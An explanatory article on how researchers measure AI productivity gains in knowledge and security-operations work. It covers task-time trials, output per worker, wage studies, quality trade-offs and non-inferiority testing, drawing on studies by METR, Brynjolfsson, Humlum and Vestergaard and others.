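# Measuring AI productivity gains by task time, in knowledge work and in security work

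## What does it mean for an AI tool to make professional work more productive?

An AI tool makes professional work more productive when its users produce more work of the same quality per hour. Most studies measure this by task time, the time a person takes to finish a defined piece of work. Researchers time people with and without the tool and report the difference. They have done this for writing, programming and, since about 2024, security work, where analysts monitor an organisation's computer systems for attacks.

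Suppose a security analyst has to write a report on an incident, a group of related warnings that the team handled as one case. The report takes 60 minutes without AI and 45 minutes when an AI assistant writes the first draft. The time saving, the percentage by which task time falls, is 25%. These two times alone are not enough to conclude that the analyst is more productive.

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) defines labour productivity, in its *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook chapter, as real output divided by hours worked. Working longer hours therefore does not in itself raise productivity, as the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) also notes. An analyst who closes ten cases in ten hours instead of eight in eight hours has raised output, but productivity is unchanged.

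Output is the harder half of the ratio to measure, because its quality can change. The UK's Office for National Statistics, ONS (2019), faces this problem with public services, which have no market price to indicate their quality. In its example, a school's output rises if it teaches more pupils with the same resources. But if those pupils also get lower exam grades, the school's quality-adjusted productivity grows more slowly or even falls. Incident reports present much the same problem. Nobody buys them, so the company's accounts won't show that the 45-minute version left out how the attacker got in.

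To call the analyst more productive, then, one would have to compare the two reports and decide how much their quality may differ before a faster finish stops counting as a gain. Other people's time matters too. If a supervisor spends 20 minutes correcting the AI-assisted report and none on the other, the team has spent 65 minutes on the first report and 60 on the second. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, dealt with this by counting the time programmers spent on a job both before and after a colleague reviewed it.

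And where did the 60 minutes come from?

### The comparison without the tool

The baseline should be the time this analyst would have needed to write this report that afternoon without the tool. Nobody can observe that time because the analyst used the tool, and every substitute is flawed. Last month's average may come from messier incidents, and a colleague who avoids AI may be a slower writer. A better manager or training in the same quarter could also have raised the team's output per hour. BLS lists worker skills, management, economies of scale and extra equipment alongside technology among the causes of rising labour productivity.

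J-PAL, a research network that tests social programmes, illustrates the problem in its *Introduction to randomized evaluations* with a subsidised rice scheme in Indonesia. Researchers wanted to know whether cards stating a household's entitlement would help poor families get their full ration. They could not observe the same households both with and without cards over the same period, so they chose at random which villages got cards. If local officials had chosen, those who ran the scheme badly might have kept the cards out, and the villages with cards would have looked better for reasons unrelated to the cards. Something similar happens with AI in offices, where the keenest staff take it up first and use it on the jobs it suits.

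A randomised trial assigns people or tasks by chance to work with or without the tool. This spreads keen and reluctant analysts, and easy and hard reports, roughly equally between the two groups, and the balance improves as the numbers grow. Microsoft's *Speed, Accuracy and Sentiment* describes a trial with 147 security professionals, in which the company gave its Copilot for Security assistant to some of them at random and took the difference in performance as the assistant's effect.

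Becker and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomised tasks instead of people. They recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed real tasks on software projects they knew well and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Because the list was fixed in advance, nobody could make AI look good by splitting one task into three. The developers completed 246 tasks, and the tasks with AI allowed took 19% longer. The gap in the raw averages was 34%, but the tasks assigned to AI were by chance slightly harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts. Chance can shift results this much, so they need a margin of error.

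The usual margin is a 95% confidence interval. If researchers ran the same experiment many times and computed a range each time, 95% of those ranges would contain the true value (Schubert, Steinhilber and colleagues, 2025, *Improving statistical reporting in psychology*). Any one published range either contains the true value or doesn't, so it is a mistake to say that it has a 95% chance of containing it. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* describes this mistake as common.

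METR (2026) gives an interval of 2% to 39% for the 19% slowdown. The data pointed to a slowdown with the AI tools of early 2025, but its size could have been anywhere from trivial to severe.

The developers had not noticed the slowdown. Before starting, they expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning specialists 38%. Asking people how much faster they have become is therefore a poor substitute for comparing their task times with and without AI. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to be three times as fast with AI. Part of that gain is probably real, since the tools had improved a great deal by then, but nobody can tell how much from a questionnaire. METR's own staff, who knew about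 the earlier mismatch, reported smaller gains in the value of their work than any other group in the survey.

Randomised trials also have a weakness that gets worse as AI tools improve, because participants must agree to do some tasks without them. METR began a second trial in August 2025 and collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI, and other developers declined to take part at all. One participant finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. Tasks with AI took 18% less time among the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less among the 47 newcomers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than either estimate, since the missing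 tasks are the ones where developers expected AI to help most.

### Time saved and work done per hour

Trial results can be stated as a time saving or as a speed-up factor, and even a clean result can mislead a reader who confuses the two. The speed-up factor is the time without AI divided by the time with AI, which is how many times as much work fits into an hour.

An analyst who spends an eight-hour day writing only incident reports, at 60 minutes each, finishes 8. If AI cuts the time per report by 30%, to 42 minutes, the analyst finishes 11.4, or 43% more. Output is multiplied by 1 divided by the new time as a fraction of the old, which here is 1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.43. If a task takes 19% longer, the factor is 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84, so the worker completes about 16% fewer tasks per hour.

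| Change in task time | Speed-up factor | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 0.84 | 16% fewer |
| 10% shorter | 1.11 | 11% more |
| 25% shorter | 1.33 | 33% more |
| 30% shorter | 1.43 | 43% more |
| 50% shorter | 2.00 | 100% more |
| 80% shorter | 5.00 | 400% more |

Confusing a percentage gain in speed with a percentage saving in time is harmless for small changes, when the two nearly agree, but not for large ones. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that Claude "speeds up individual tasks by about 80%". The company had Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would take with and without AI, and the average without AI was about 90 minutes. A 90-minute task would take 50 minutes if 80% is a gain in speed, but 18 minutes if it is a time saving. METR (2026), in a May note on measuring uplift (the gain that AI gives a worker over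 a stated set of tasks), interprets the figure as a time saving, which means the tasks are done five times as fast.

That note uses the other convention for its own example. An engineer's day of documents and code changes shrinks from 8 hours to 6, and METR writes the uplift as +33%. The incident report that went from 60 minutes to 45 shrank by the same proportion, which is a 25% time saving, and both numbers are correct. Becker and colleagues call a fall in task time a "speedup" but acknowledge in a footnote that this is a mild abuse of language, since speed is a rate and they measured a change in time.

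Summaries can mislead readers by putting increases in output per hour next to reductions in task time. A review of the evidence in The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that customer service staff resolved 14 to 15% more issues per hour with an AI assistant and that programmers finished a coding task 55.8% faster. The 55.8% is a reduction in task time, equivalent to a 126% increase in tasks per hour. The programmers' gain was therefore nearly nine times the customer service gain, not about four times, as a reader would conclude from comparing the two reported percentages.

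### The terms of security work

An organisation's security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches its systems for attacks and responds to them. Software sends the team automatic warnings, called alerts, and the team treats a group of related alerts as one incident. Analysts then do triage, which means sorting the cases into harmless and dangerous. Employees also add cases by reporting emails they suspect of phishing, which are messages that pose as trustworthy in order to steal passwords or plant malicious software.

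Suppose an analyst reviews 100 reported emails, 12 of them malicious. This is close to the proportion that *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), a Microsoft study of the company's own AI product, found in a random sample from live operations, where 11.88% were malicious. The analyst flags 21 emails as dangerous, and 9 of them are malicious. Precision is the share of flagged emails that are malicious, here 9 out of 21, or 43%. Recall is the share of malicious emails that the analyst flags, here 9 out of 12, or 75%. Professionals who worked without AI in Bono's trial had similar averages, with 42% precision and 79% recall.

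Overall accuracy would be close to useless for judging this work. The analyst in the example judged 85 of the 100 emails correctly, catching 9 threats and clearing 76 harmless messages. Someone who marked all 100 as harmless without opening any would get 88 right and finish within minutes, but would let every attack through. That person would also rank as the most productive member of the team if productivity were measured in emails per hour.

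Security work is therefore a hard test for any measure based on time. Most cases are harmless, and clearing them takes most of the hours. According to Microsoft figures in Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations*, an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to confirm that a reported email is harmless. At 30 minutes each, the 88 harmless emails alone would take 44 hours.

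A missed threat also does an organisation much more harm than a false alarm, so Bono paid participants partly by points, with four for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one. On that scale, the analyst's 3 misses lose as many points as the 12 false alarms. That ratio was set for an experiment, though, and a missed email that leads to a stolen administrator password could do far more than four times the damage of a false alarm.

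Working faster in a SOC reduces security risk as well as saving wages. Microsoft notes that the volume of reported emails slows the response and raises the risk that analysts miss a genuine threat. While an analyst works through a long queue of harmless messages, an attacker who already has a password can keep using it, which is why SOCs also track how quickly they respond.

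## Why measure time on tasks instead of wages or output?

Suppose a company gives an AI assistant to the ten analysts in its SOC, and the time they need for an incident report falls from 60 minutes to 45. Timing the reports will reveal the difference on the first day. The number of incidents each analyst closes may not change, because it depends on attackers and the alert software, and analysts who already kept up with the queue will close the same cases as before. Their wages won't change either, at least until the next pay review.

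Economists studying AI at work measure task time, output per worker, and wages. Task time is how long a given piece of work takes, output per worker is how much people finish in an hour or a month, and wages show how much of a gain reaches the people who do the work. A real gain on one measure can leave the other two unchanged, so some studies that seem to contradict each other have measured different things.

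### Output per worker

Output per hour is productivity itself, so it is the best measure wherever researchers can count what people produce. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) counted the issues that customer support agents at a large software company resolved per hour. The agents answered technical questions from small US businesses by text chat. New chats went to whichever agent was free, so agents could not pick the easy ones.

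The assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-3 language model, followed each chat and suggested replies, which the agent could send, edit or ignore. Only two trainers introduced it, in three-hour sessions, so agents on the same team started at different times over the autumn and winter of 2020–21. This let the researchers use a method called difference-in-differences, in which they took the change in an agent's output after the assistant arrived and subtracted the change over the same months among agents who did not have it yet. The subtraction removes the effects of lasting differences between agents and of anything that affected everyone at once, such as the tax season.

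In the 2023 version, the assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14% on average and by 34% for novices and low-skilled agents. In the revised full text of 2024, Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported gains of 15% and 30%. The most skilled agents gained little, and the quality of their chats fell slightly.

When the researchers compare each agent with his or her own earlier record, the gain is 15%, or 0.30 issues on a base of 1.97. A cruder comparison gives 24%, which exaggerates the effect because the agents who got the assistant were already better than their colleagues. Managers also chose who trained first, so the evidence is weaker than it would be with random assignment.

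A timed task would have missed part of this gain. With the assistant, the average chat became 8.5% shorter, down 3.7 minutes from 43, which alone would let an agent handle about 9% more chats per hour. Agents handled about 15% more because they also overlapped their chats a little more. They already worked on several chats at once, since 2.4 chats an hour at 43 minutes each adds up to 103 minutes of chat.

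An experiment that lasts an afternoon would also have missed how agents learned over several months. Agents who had the assistant from their first day reached 2.5 resolved issues per hour after two months, while agents without it took eight to ten months. During software outages, agents who had used the assistant for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, although outages were rare and the estimates are noisy.

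Even a good unit of output can mislead, since a closed chat is not always a solved problem. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the share of issues resolved and customer satisfaction hardly changed on average. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports less reassuring results from a field experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. The lowest-ranked fifth of agents responded about 12% faster with AI, but the top fifth took about 9% longer, and the share of their customers who came back within ten minutes rose by 3.5 percentage points. A plain count of chats would have included those repeat contacts as extra output.

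Security work lacks even this imperfect unit. Part of a SOC's output is attacks that did not succeed, and a year without a break-in may mean that the team was good or that nobody competent attacked. Companies can count closed alerts instead, but useful work can lower that count. If an engineer repairs a faulty detection rule that had been producing 300 false alerts a day, the team closes 300 fewer alerts a day.

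Much professional work presents the same difficulty. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* notes that analysts and lawyers make decisions and reduce risk, neither of which can be counted in standard units. It cites a Deloitte survey in which 60% of executives used activity counts, such as emails sent, to measure productivity. Once pay or promotion depends on such a count, people work to raise it. Generative AI makes that easy, because drafts and closed tickets are the easiest things for it to produce.

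### Wages and hours

In a fully competitive labour market, wages would measure productivity even in jobs whose output nobody can count, which would make them well suited to studying security work. If an analyst became 10% more productive, other employers would bid for that analyst until their pay had risen by about 10%.

Real pay follows productivity only loosely. Contracts fix wages for a year or more, many employers face little competition for their staff, and a manager who doesn't know that an analyst uses a chatbot has no reason to pay the analyst more for it. The National Academies note that US wage growth has lagged productivity growth over the past 20 to 30 years.

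The most thorough attempt to detect AI's effect on pay comes from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed workers in 11 occupations that chatbots can plausibly help, including accountants, software developers, lawyers and teachers. They invited 115,000 people in late 2024, and about 25,000 from 7,000 workplaces gave complete answers. Statistics Denmark linked the answers to official records of each person's monthly earnings and hours, so workers reported their own chatbot use but did not have to recall their earnings.

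Two years after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the estimated effect of chatbots on users' earnings and recorded hours was zero, with a margin of error that rules out average effects above 2%. Users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged the tools and 4% if not, but this gap existed before ChatGPT came out and did not change afterwards. The researchers also found no effect among daily users, among people who said they saved over an hour a day, or in any single occupation, though the margins of error there are wider. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

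Yet users also said that chatbots saved them an average of 3% of their working hours. The researchers calculated this from how often people said they used a chatbot and how many minutes they said it saved on a day of use. Someone who used one weekly and chose the band of 15 to 60 minutes counted as saving 37.5 minutes a week, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week. Average savings ranged from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing staff.

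In an earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) estimated that pass-through, the share of a productivity gain that reaches the worker's earnings, was 3 to 7%. At a pass-through of 5%, someone who saves 3% of working hours would earn 0.15% more, or 60 kroner on a monthly salary of 40,000 kroner. The competitive model predicts a pass-through close to 100% for gains that come from the worker's own initiative. Other research they cite found 26% for worker-specific gains in Sweden and 5 to 15% for firm-specific gains.

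The 3 to 7% figure deserves less confidence than the zero effect on earnings. It compares the time people said they had saved with the pay rise they said they had received, and it cannot be confirmed from official records because earnings vary too much. Earnings changes among otherwise similar Danish workers have a standard deviation of about 30 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.15% rise, a simple comparison would need more than 600,000 people in each of two groups. If workers overstated their savings, as METR's developers did, the share of the real gain that reached pay was probably higher. Humlum and Vestergaard urged caution about the figure, and the main text of the 2026 version does not repeat it.

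The Danish data do show changes that timed tasks cannot measure. About 17% of chatbot users in workplaces that promoted the tools had taken on entirely new tasks, such as checking AI-written text. Users were also more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers, but there were too few of them to affect average earnings.

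### The wage evidence since 2025

Other researchers have since found effects on pay, and they dispute how well the Danish result applies elsewhere. Makridis and Johnston, writing in ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argue that Danish pay may be slow to respond because about 82% of Danish workers have collective bargaining, compared with about 12% in the US. They also object to comparing AI users with non-users in the same occupation. If AI makes a whole industry grow and raises everyone's pay, the difference between the two groups stays at zero.

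Makridis and Johnston instead compared industries in the same US state that differed, before the pandemic, in how much of their work AI could affect. By 2024, industries one standard deviation more exposed had about 10% more output, 3.9% more employment and a 4.8% larger total wage bill. Wages make up roughly 60% of output, so the extra wages equal about 2.9% of output, or about 29 cents of each extra dollar of output. Hourly wages were about 1% higher. They started to rise in 2022, a year after output and employment, which the researchers link to the timing of pay negotiations.

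That one-year delay is a good reason not to judge a new tool by its effect on wages. The size of the effect on output is less convincing, because output in these industries began to pull ahead in 2021, when few firms had generative AI, and industries with many programmers had other reasons to grow during the pandemic. Makridis and Johnston attribute the early start to business tools such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

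Humlum and Vestergaard partly answer both objections. Most of the Danish workers they studied negotiate pay every year, and they found no effect among software developers and marketing staff, whose pay is the most flexible. The 11 occupations they studied also kept a steady 20% share of all Danish earnings and hours, which we would not expect if AI had raised pay for users and non-users alike.

The evidence on pay is more positive in Europe. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Alex Imas, 2026), a running survey of the research, describes a study of over 12,000 European firms in which AI raised labour productivity by 4% and firms that adopted it paid higher wages. Averages over whole occupations may still take years to change, because so many workers do not use the tools. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed US workers until May 2026,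 found that more than 70% of workers used generative AI in only one in six occupations, and that no single task reached that share.

Pay can also stay level while employment changes. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their peers in less exposed work. Base pay showed no such adjustment. The paper describes this pattern without claiming to prove that AI caused it. In Denmark, where young people's employment fell in a similar way, Humlum and Vestergaard found that the firms adopting chatbots did not drive the fall. Whatever the cause, a study of wages leaves out people who were not hired.

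### Why researchers use task time

All work takes time, so a SOC manager can add up the hours spent writing incident reports, reviewing emails and repairing detection rules, even though the outputs can't be added together. Time also converts into money. If an analyst costs $60 an hour, a report that takes 15 minutes less costs $15 less to write.

Task time changes as soon as somebody uses the tool. It also suits randomised experiments, because researchers can ask an analyst to work without AI for an afternoon but hardly for two years.

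Timed experiments also need far fewer people than studies of earnings, because a tool's effect on one task is large compared with the ordinary variation in how long that task takes. Imas describes an experiment on professional writing in which people with ChatGPT finished 0.8 standard deviations faster than those without. About 25 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect that size. For the same chance of detecting a 3% change in Danish earnings, which vary by 30 percentage points, a study would need about 1,600 people in each group.

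| Measure | Question | Study | Who took part | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task time | How long does this piece of work take? | Becker and colleagues | 16 developers, 246 tasks | 19% longer |
| Output per worker | How much do people finish per hour? | Brynjolfsson and colleagues | 5,172 support agents | 15% more issues resolved |
| Wages and hours | How much of the gain reaches pay? | Humlum and Vestergaard | 25,000 workers | No change; effects above 2% ruled out |

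### The case against time

Time is an input, so a researcher who measures only time has to assume that the output stayed the same. But an AI-assisted report may be worse than the one it replaced, which the next section discusses. The report may also have been unnecessary, and more careful timing would not show that.

Task time also does not measure what people do with the minutes they save. The $15 saved on a report is a real gain only if the analyst, or someone else, uses the quarter of an hour to do something worth at least $15. Of the Danish workers who saved time, 85% said they had used some of it for other tasks, about 30% had put more time into the same task, and fewer than 10% had taken longer breaks or more leisure. These answers are encouraging, but the workers were reporting on their own diligence. The Decoder describes a randomised trial with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies,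 in which regular users of an AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week. The researchers found no clear sign that the time had gone into other work.

A tool can also save one person time but create work for another. In the Danish survey, 10% of teachers who had never used a chatbot said that chatbots had given them new work, mostly dealing with pupils who did use them. An experiment that timed only the pupils' essays would have found a large saving and missed the teachers' extra work.

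Timing a task requires a clear start and finish, so researchers tend to choose tasks that have both. Judging whether an email is malicious has a clear end, but looking for an intruder whom no alert has caught does not, because an analyst who finds nothing after six hours could always keep looking. Persuading the finance department to stop sharing passwords has no clear end either. If AI helps most with tasks that are easy to time, timed experiments will overstate how much it helps over a whole week.

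In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard reported that Danish chatbot users said they saved 2.8% of their working hours, while experiments on the same occupations had found gains of 15% or more. They attributed part of the gap to experimenters favoring the occupations where chatbots help most, and part to the lack of training and support in ordinary workplaces. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the experiments measured work done with the tool, while the survey spread the saving over all working hours. Still, multiplying an experimental result by a whole payroll would have greatly overstated the saving.

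Researchers can reduce this bias by drawing tasks from people's real work, as METR did when the developers in its study listed the work they already planned to do. A SOC could similarly sample cases at random from last month's queue. The sample would represent the queue fairly, but it would miss any work analysts do without a ticket.

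## When does finishing faster count as a productivity gain?

Finishing faster is a productivity gain if the work is at least as good as before and the time saved doesn't become extra work for someone else. If the work gets worse, whether it is a gain depends on the consequences of the extra mistakes.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) imagines two analysts who have to write the same one-page brief with figures from three companies' accounts, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. Both get an AI draft that contains two wrong figures. One analyst checks the draft against the accounts, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, accepts it unchanged and finishes in 6 minutes. Measured by task time, the second analyst is far more productive, but someone else will have to find the two wrong figures, perhaps after acting on them.

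### Four combinations of speed and quality

Lijo therefore measures both the time saved and the change in the share of finished work that contains an error an independent checker would find. A tool that makes people slower without improving their work is clearly a loss, but other combinations of speed and quality are harder to judge.

Work can get faster without getting worse. Programmers using GitHub Copilot finished a task 55.8% faster and were 7 percentage points more likely to complete it, though the difference in completion was small enough to be chance. Quality can also improve. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), clinical research coordinators took much less time to pull information out of the plans for medical trials when they used AI, and they scored about half a standard deviation higher.

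In an experiment that Lijo re-analysed, consultants using AI worked faster but were less accurate. The researchers had picked a problem that looked like ordinary consulting work but that OpenAI's GPT-4 handled badly. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% reached the right answer. With GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and only 60% were right.

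*Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports a randomised trial in which physicians decided how to treat patients described in written cases. Those with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer per case than the others, who took eleven and a half minutes. But they scored 6.5 percentage points higher, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*.

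| Combination | Example | Time with AI | Quality with AI | Productivity gain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster and as good | Programmers | 56% less | No clear change in success rate | Yes |
| Faster and better | Research coordinators | Much less | Half a standard deviation higher | Yes |
| Faster and worse | Consultants | 30% less | 24.5 points fewer right answers | Depends on the cost of a wrong answer |
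| Slower and better | Physicians | About 2 minutes more per case | 6.5 points higher | Depends on the value of a better decision |

Finishing faster is a gain if the work is at least as good, no matter how much one values quality. The consultants worked faster but less accurately, and the physicians did the reverse, so whether either result is a gain depends on how much quality is worth relative to time.

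### A price on failure

The incident report in the earlier example takes 60 minutes without AI and 45 with it, a time saving of 25%. Suppose a supervisor rejects 10% of the reports written without AI and 20% of those written with it.

If each rejected report takes the team an extra 90 minutes, the average report takes 60 + 0.10 × 90 = 69 minutes without AI and 45 + 0.20 × 90 = 63 minutes with it. The team saves 6 minutes out of 69, or about 9%.

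The tool saves 15 minutes per report and adds one failure per ten reports, so it breaks even when each added failure takes up 15 ÷ 0.10 = 150 minutes. If failures take up more time than that, the team would be better off without the tool.

| Cost of one failure | Average without AI | Average with AI | Change in total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 minutes | 45 minutes | 25% less |
| 90 minutes | 69 minutes | 63 minutes | 9% less |
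| 150 minutes | 75 minutes | 75 minutes | None |
| 240 minutes | 84 minutes | 93 minutes | 11% more |
| 600 minutes | 120 minutes | 165 minutes | 38% more |

Lijo recommends publishing the break-even figure instead of a single score, because how heavily an error should count differs between workplaces. For the consultants, the break-even figure was about 48 minutes, or about 1.3 times what the whole task had taken without AI. GPT-4 helped them only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less time than that, and few clients would believe that bad strategic advice can be undone so quickly.

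The average time lost per failure has to include the worst cases. Suppose 19 out of 20 rejected reports waste an hour each, while the twentieth misleads the team about which accounts the attacker controls and wastes 40 hours. The average is 177 minutes, and the team loses time by using the tool. A manager who excluded the 40-hour case as an outlier would get an average of 60 minutes and conclude that the tool saves 14%.

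### All the time, including other people's

AI often speeds up only part of a job. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias et al., 2025) tested models from OpenAI and others on tasks from 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks in the main comparison, human experts needed 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 was about 90 times as fast. But a professional would have to read GPT-5's draft before using it, and sometimes throw it away.

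The researchers estimated the total time by adding about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5 to do the task, 109 minutes for an expert to review the result, and the time to redo the work when it wasn't good enough. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human's only 39% of the time, so the estimate includes the expert's full 404 minutes for the task in the other 61% of cases, which adds 0.61 × 404 = 246 minutes. The total is 360 minutes, a speed-up factor of 1.12. With repeated attempts before the expert took over, the factor was 1.39. For GPT-4o, an older model whose drafts graders preferred 12.5% of the time, one attempt gave a factor of 0.87, so the expert would have finished sooner without it.

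The estimate depends heavily on the standard for accepting a draft. A draft is accepted only if GPT-5 beats a seasoned professional, but other experts who re-examined the losing drafts rated only about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. If the expert redid only those, the average would fall to about 185 minutes and the factor would be roughly 2.2. Later models win more often, but better drafts alone can't raise the factor above 404 ÷ 109 = 3.7, because review would still take 109 minutes even if every draft were instant and perfect.

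A comparison between people with and without AI therefore needs to give both groups the same task and the same acceptance standard. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI can also change the task itself. An analyst who used to read the system logs to write a report may now only edit an AI-written summary of them. The report looks the same, but the analyst can no longer answer the supervisor's questions about what is in the logs.

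Waiting also counts, but how much depends on what the person does in the meantime. Hands-on time is the time someone spends working on a task, while elapsed time runs from start to finish, including waiting. If an AI tool takes ten minutes to draft a report, the analyst spends little hands-on time on the report if they clear other alerts while the tool runs, but all ten minutes if they watch the screen.

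Rework after the handover also counts toward task time, so Becker and colleagues timed the fixes that followed a colleague's review. Lijo reanalyzed their data and found that these fixes took 14.9 minutes per task with AI allowed and 9.7 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Checking less looks like working faster

The quickest way to save time with AI is to stop checking its output. Lijo models checking as a search that takes 5 minutes on average to find an error, if there is one. Fixing the error takes 10 minutes, while an error that gets out takes up 600 minutes later. If a draft contains an error, another minute of checking has a one in five chance of finding it, which saves 590 minutes. Checking is worthwhile as long as more than 5 ÷ 590, or about 0.85%, of drafts contain an error.

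Suppose 20% of drafts contain an error, but the person checking them believes only 2% do. In the model, this person checks too briefly and appears to save about 12 minutes per draft compared with someone who knows the true rate. But ten times as many errors get through, and once the time lost to them is counted, the person has a net loss of about 33 minutes per draft.

Lijo tested this idea on an AI reviewer instead of people. When 30% of drafts contained a wrong figure and the prompt gave the true rate, the reviewer caught every wrong figure. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, it checked far less and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. The result applies to people only by analogy, but an office where everyone has heard that the new model rarely makes mistakes would be in a similar position.

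Small trials can miss rare errors. *GDPval* reports that experts judged about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts to be harmful or dangerously wrong, such as a wrong diagnosis. That is at most about 2% of all its drafts, and the paper acknowledges that its speed estimates leave out the consequences of such mistakes. If 2% of reports contain a disastrous error, a trial with 50 reports has a 36% chance of containing none. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 2%, a team would have to audit about 150 reports and find no disastrous errors. For a rate of 0.85%, it would need 352.

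### Abandoned cases

Average task time also falls when people give up on hard cases. Suppose eight incidents take 50 minutes each and two take 100, for an average of 60 minutes. If analysts using an AI tool that saves no time finish the eight easy incidents and pass the two hard ones to a colleague, their average falls to 50 minutes, which looks like a 17% time saving.

Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) encountered a version of this problem at Figma, a design software company, in *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* They timed 50 designers and 50 product managers on three tasks, with or without the company's AI tool, and measured time only for those who finished. On the hardest task, only 56% of product managers finished, and having the tool raised their chance of finishing by 38 percentage points. The managers who finished without it were probably the most capable, so comparing finishers'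 times may understate how much the tool helped. In a security operations center (SOC) where analysts can pass cases on, the bias could just as easily overstate the tool's benefit.

The remedy is to divide each group's total time, including failed attempts, by the number of cases it finished to the agreed standard. Both groups also need comparable cases from a list fixed in advance, as in METR's first trial.

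### Costs that arrive months later

Some drawbacks appear only after a trial has ended. In *Speed at the Cost of Quality*, He, Miller and colleagues (2025) studied Cursor, a code editor whose built-in AI agent can change many files at once. Like Brynjolfsson and colleagues, they used difference-in-differences. They compared 806 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that had added a Cursor settings file, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 similar projects that had not.

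In the first month, the projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have. The increase was gone after two months, but two measures of quality stayed worse. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by 30%, and a score for how hard the code is to understand rose by 42%.

He and colleagues estimate that a 42% increase in a project's code complexity reduces the code added the following month by roughly a fifth. This explains only part of the lost gain, since complexity would have had to rise to about four times its old level to erase all of it. They think many developers also became frustrated with Cursor and stopped using it. The settings file shows that somebody tried the editor, but not how long they used it.

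Much of the rise in warnings came from the projects having more code. After adjusting for size, Cursor increased complexity by about 9%. The projects were open-source and often run by volunteers, so a company with compulsory code review might catch more of the problems. The tools also date from 2024 and 2025. Even so, a one-month trial would have shown a very large gain.

Detection rules in a SOC could produce the same pattern. Suppose AI lets an engineer write a rule in 20 minutes instead of 60, but the rule raises two extra false alerts a week, each taking 10 minutes to dismiss. Dismissing them uses up the 40 minutes saved within two weeks, and takes another 20 minutes every week after that.

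### Ways to hold quality fixed

Researchers have to account for quality to compare task times fairly. One option is to adjust the times statistically for accuracy, which the section on timed security tasks explains. The others account for quality in the design of the trial.

The simplest way to check quality when timing a task is to set a pass mark. In Stewart and colleagues' trial, participants had to reproduce a design shown in a picture, and a moderator stopped the clock only after confirming that their work matched it. A pass mark works when the right result is known beforehand, but it doesn't measure quality above the mark and gives people a reason to do just enough to pass.

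Another option is to test whether quality fell by more than an acceptable amount. Many studies report that quality "did not differ significantly", but that can just mean the study was too small. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, discusses a trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 4 points worse with GPT-4 to 8 points better. The reviewers call this a null finding and "not evidence of equivalence".

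In a non-inferiority trial, researchers set a margin in advance, which is the largest fall in quality they would accept. They conclude that the new method is good enough only if the whole confidence interval stays within that margin. In the diagnosis trial, GPT-4 would have passed with a margin of 5 points but not with a margin of 3, so anyone who chose the margin after seeing the interval could have picked one that gave the result they wanted.

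Trials that test whether AI lowers quality by more than a set margin need many cases. Suppose reviewers reject 10% of reports written without AI and 12% of those written with it, and the largest acceptable increase is 5 percentage points. With 100 reports in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about −7 to +11 points, so the tool fails the test because the interval extends past 5. With 1,000 reports in each group, the interval runs from −0.7 to +4.7 points, and the tool passes.

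Choosing a margin for extra failures implies a judgment about how much saved time makes up for each one. If AI saves 15 minutes per report and each failure loses 600 minutes, the time saved offsets at most 2.5 extra failures per 100 reports. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a tool could pass the test and still lose time overall.

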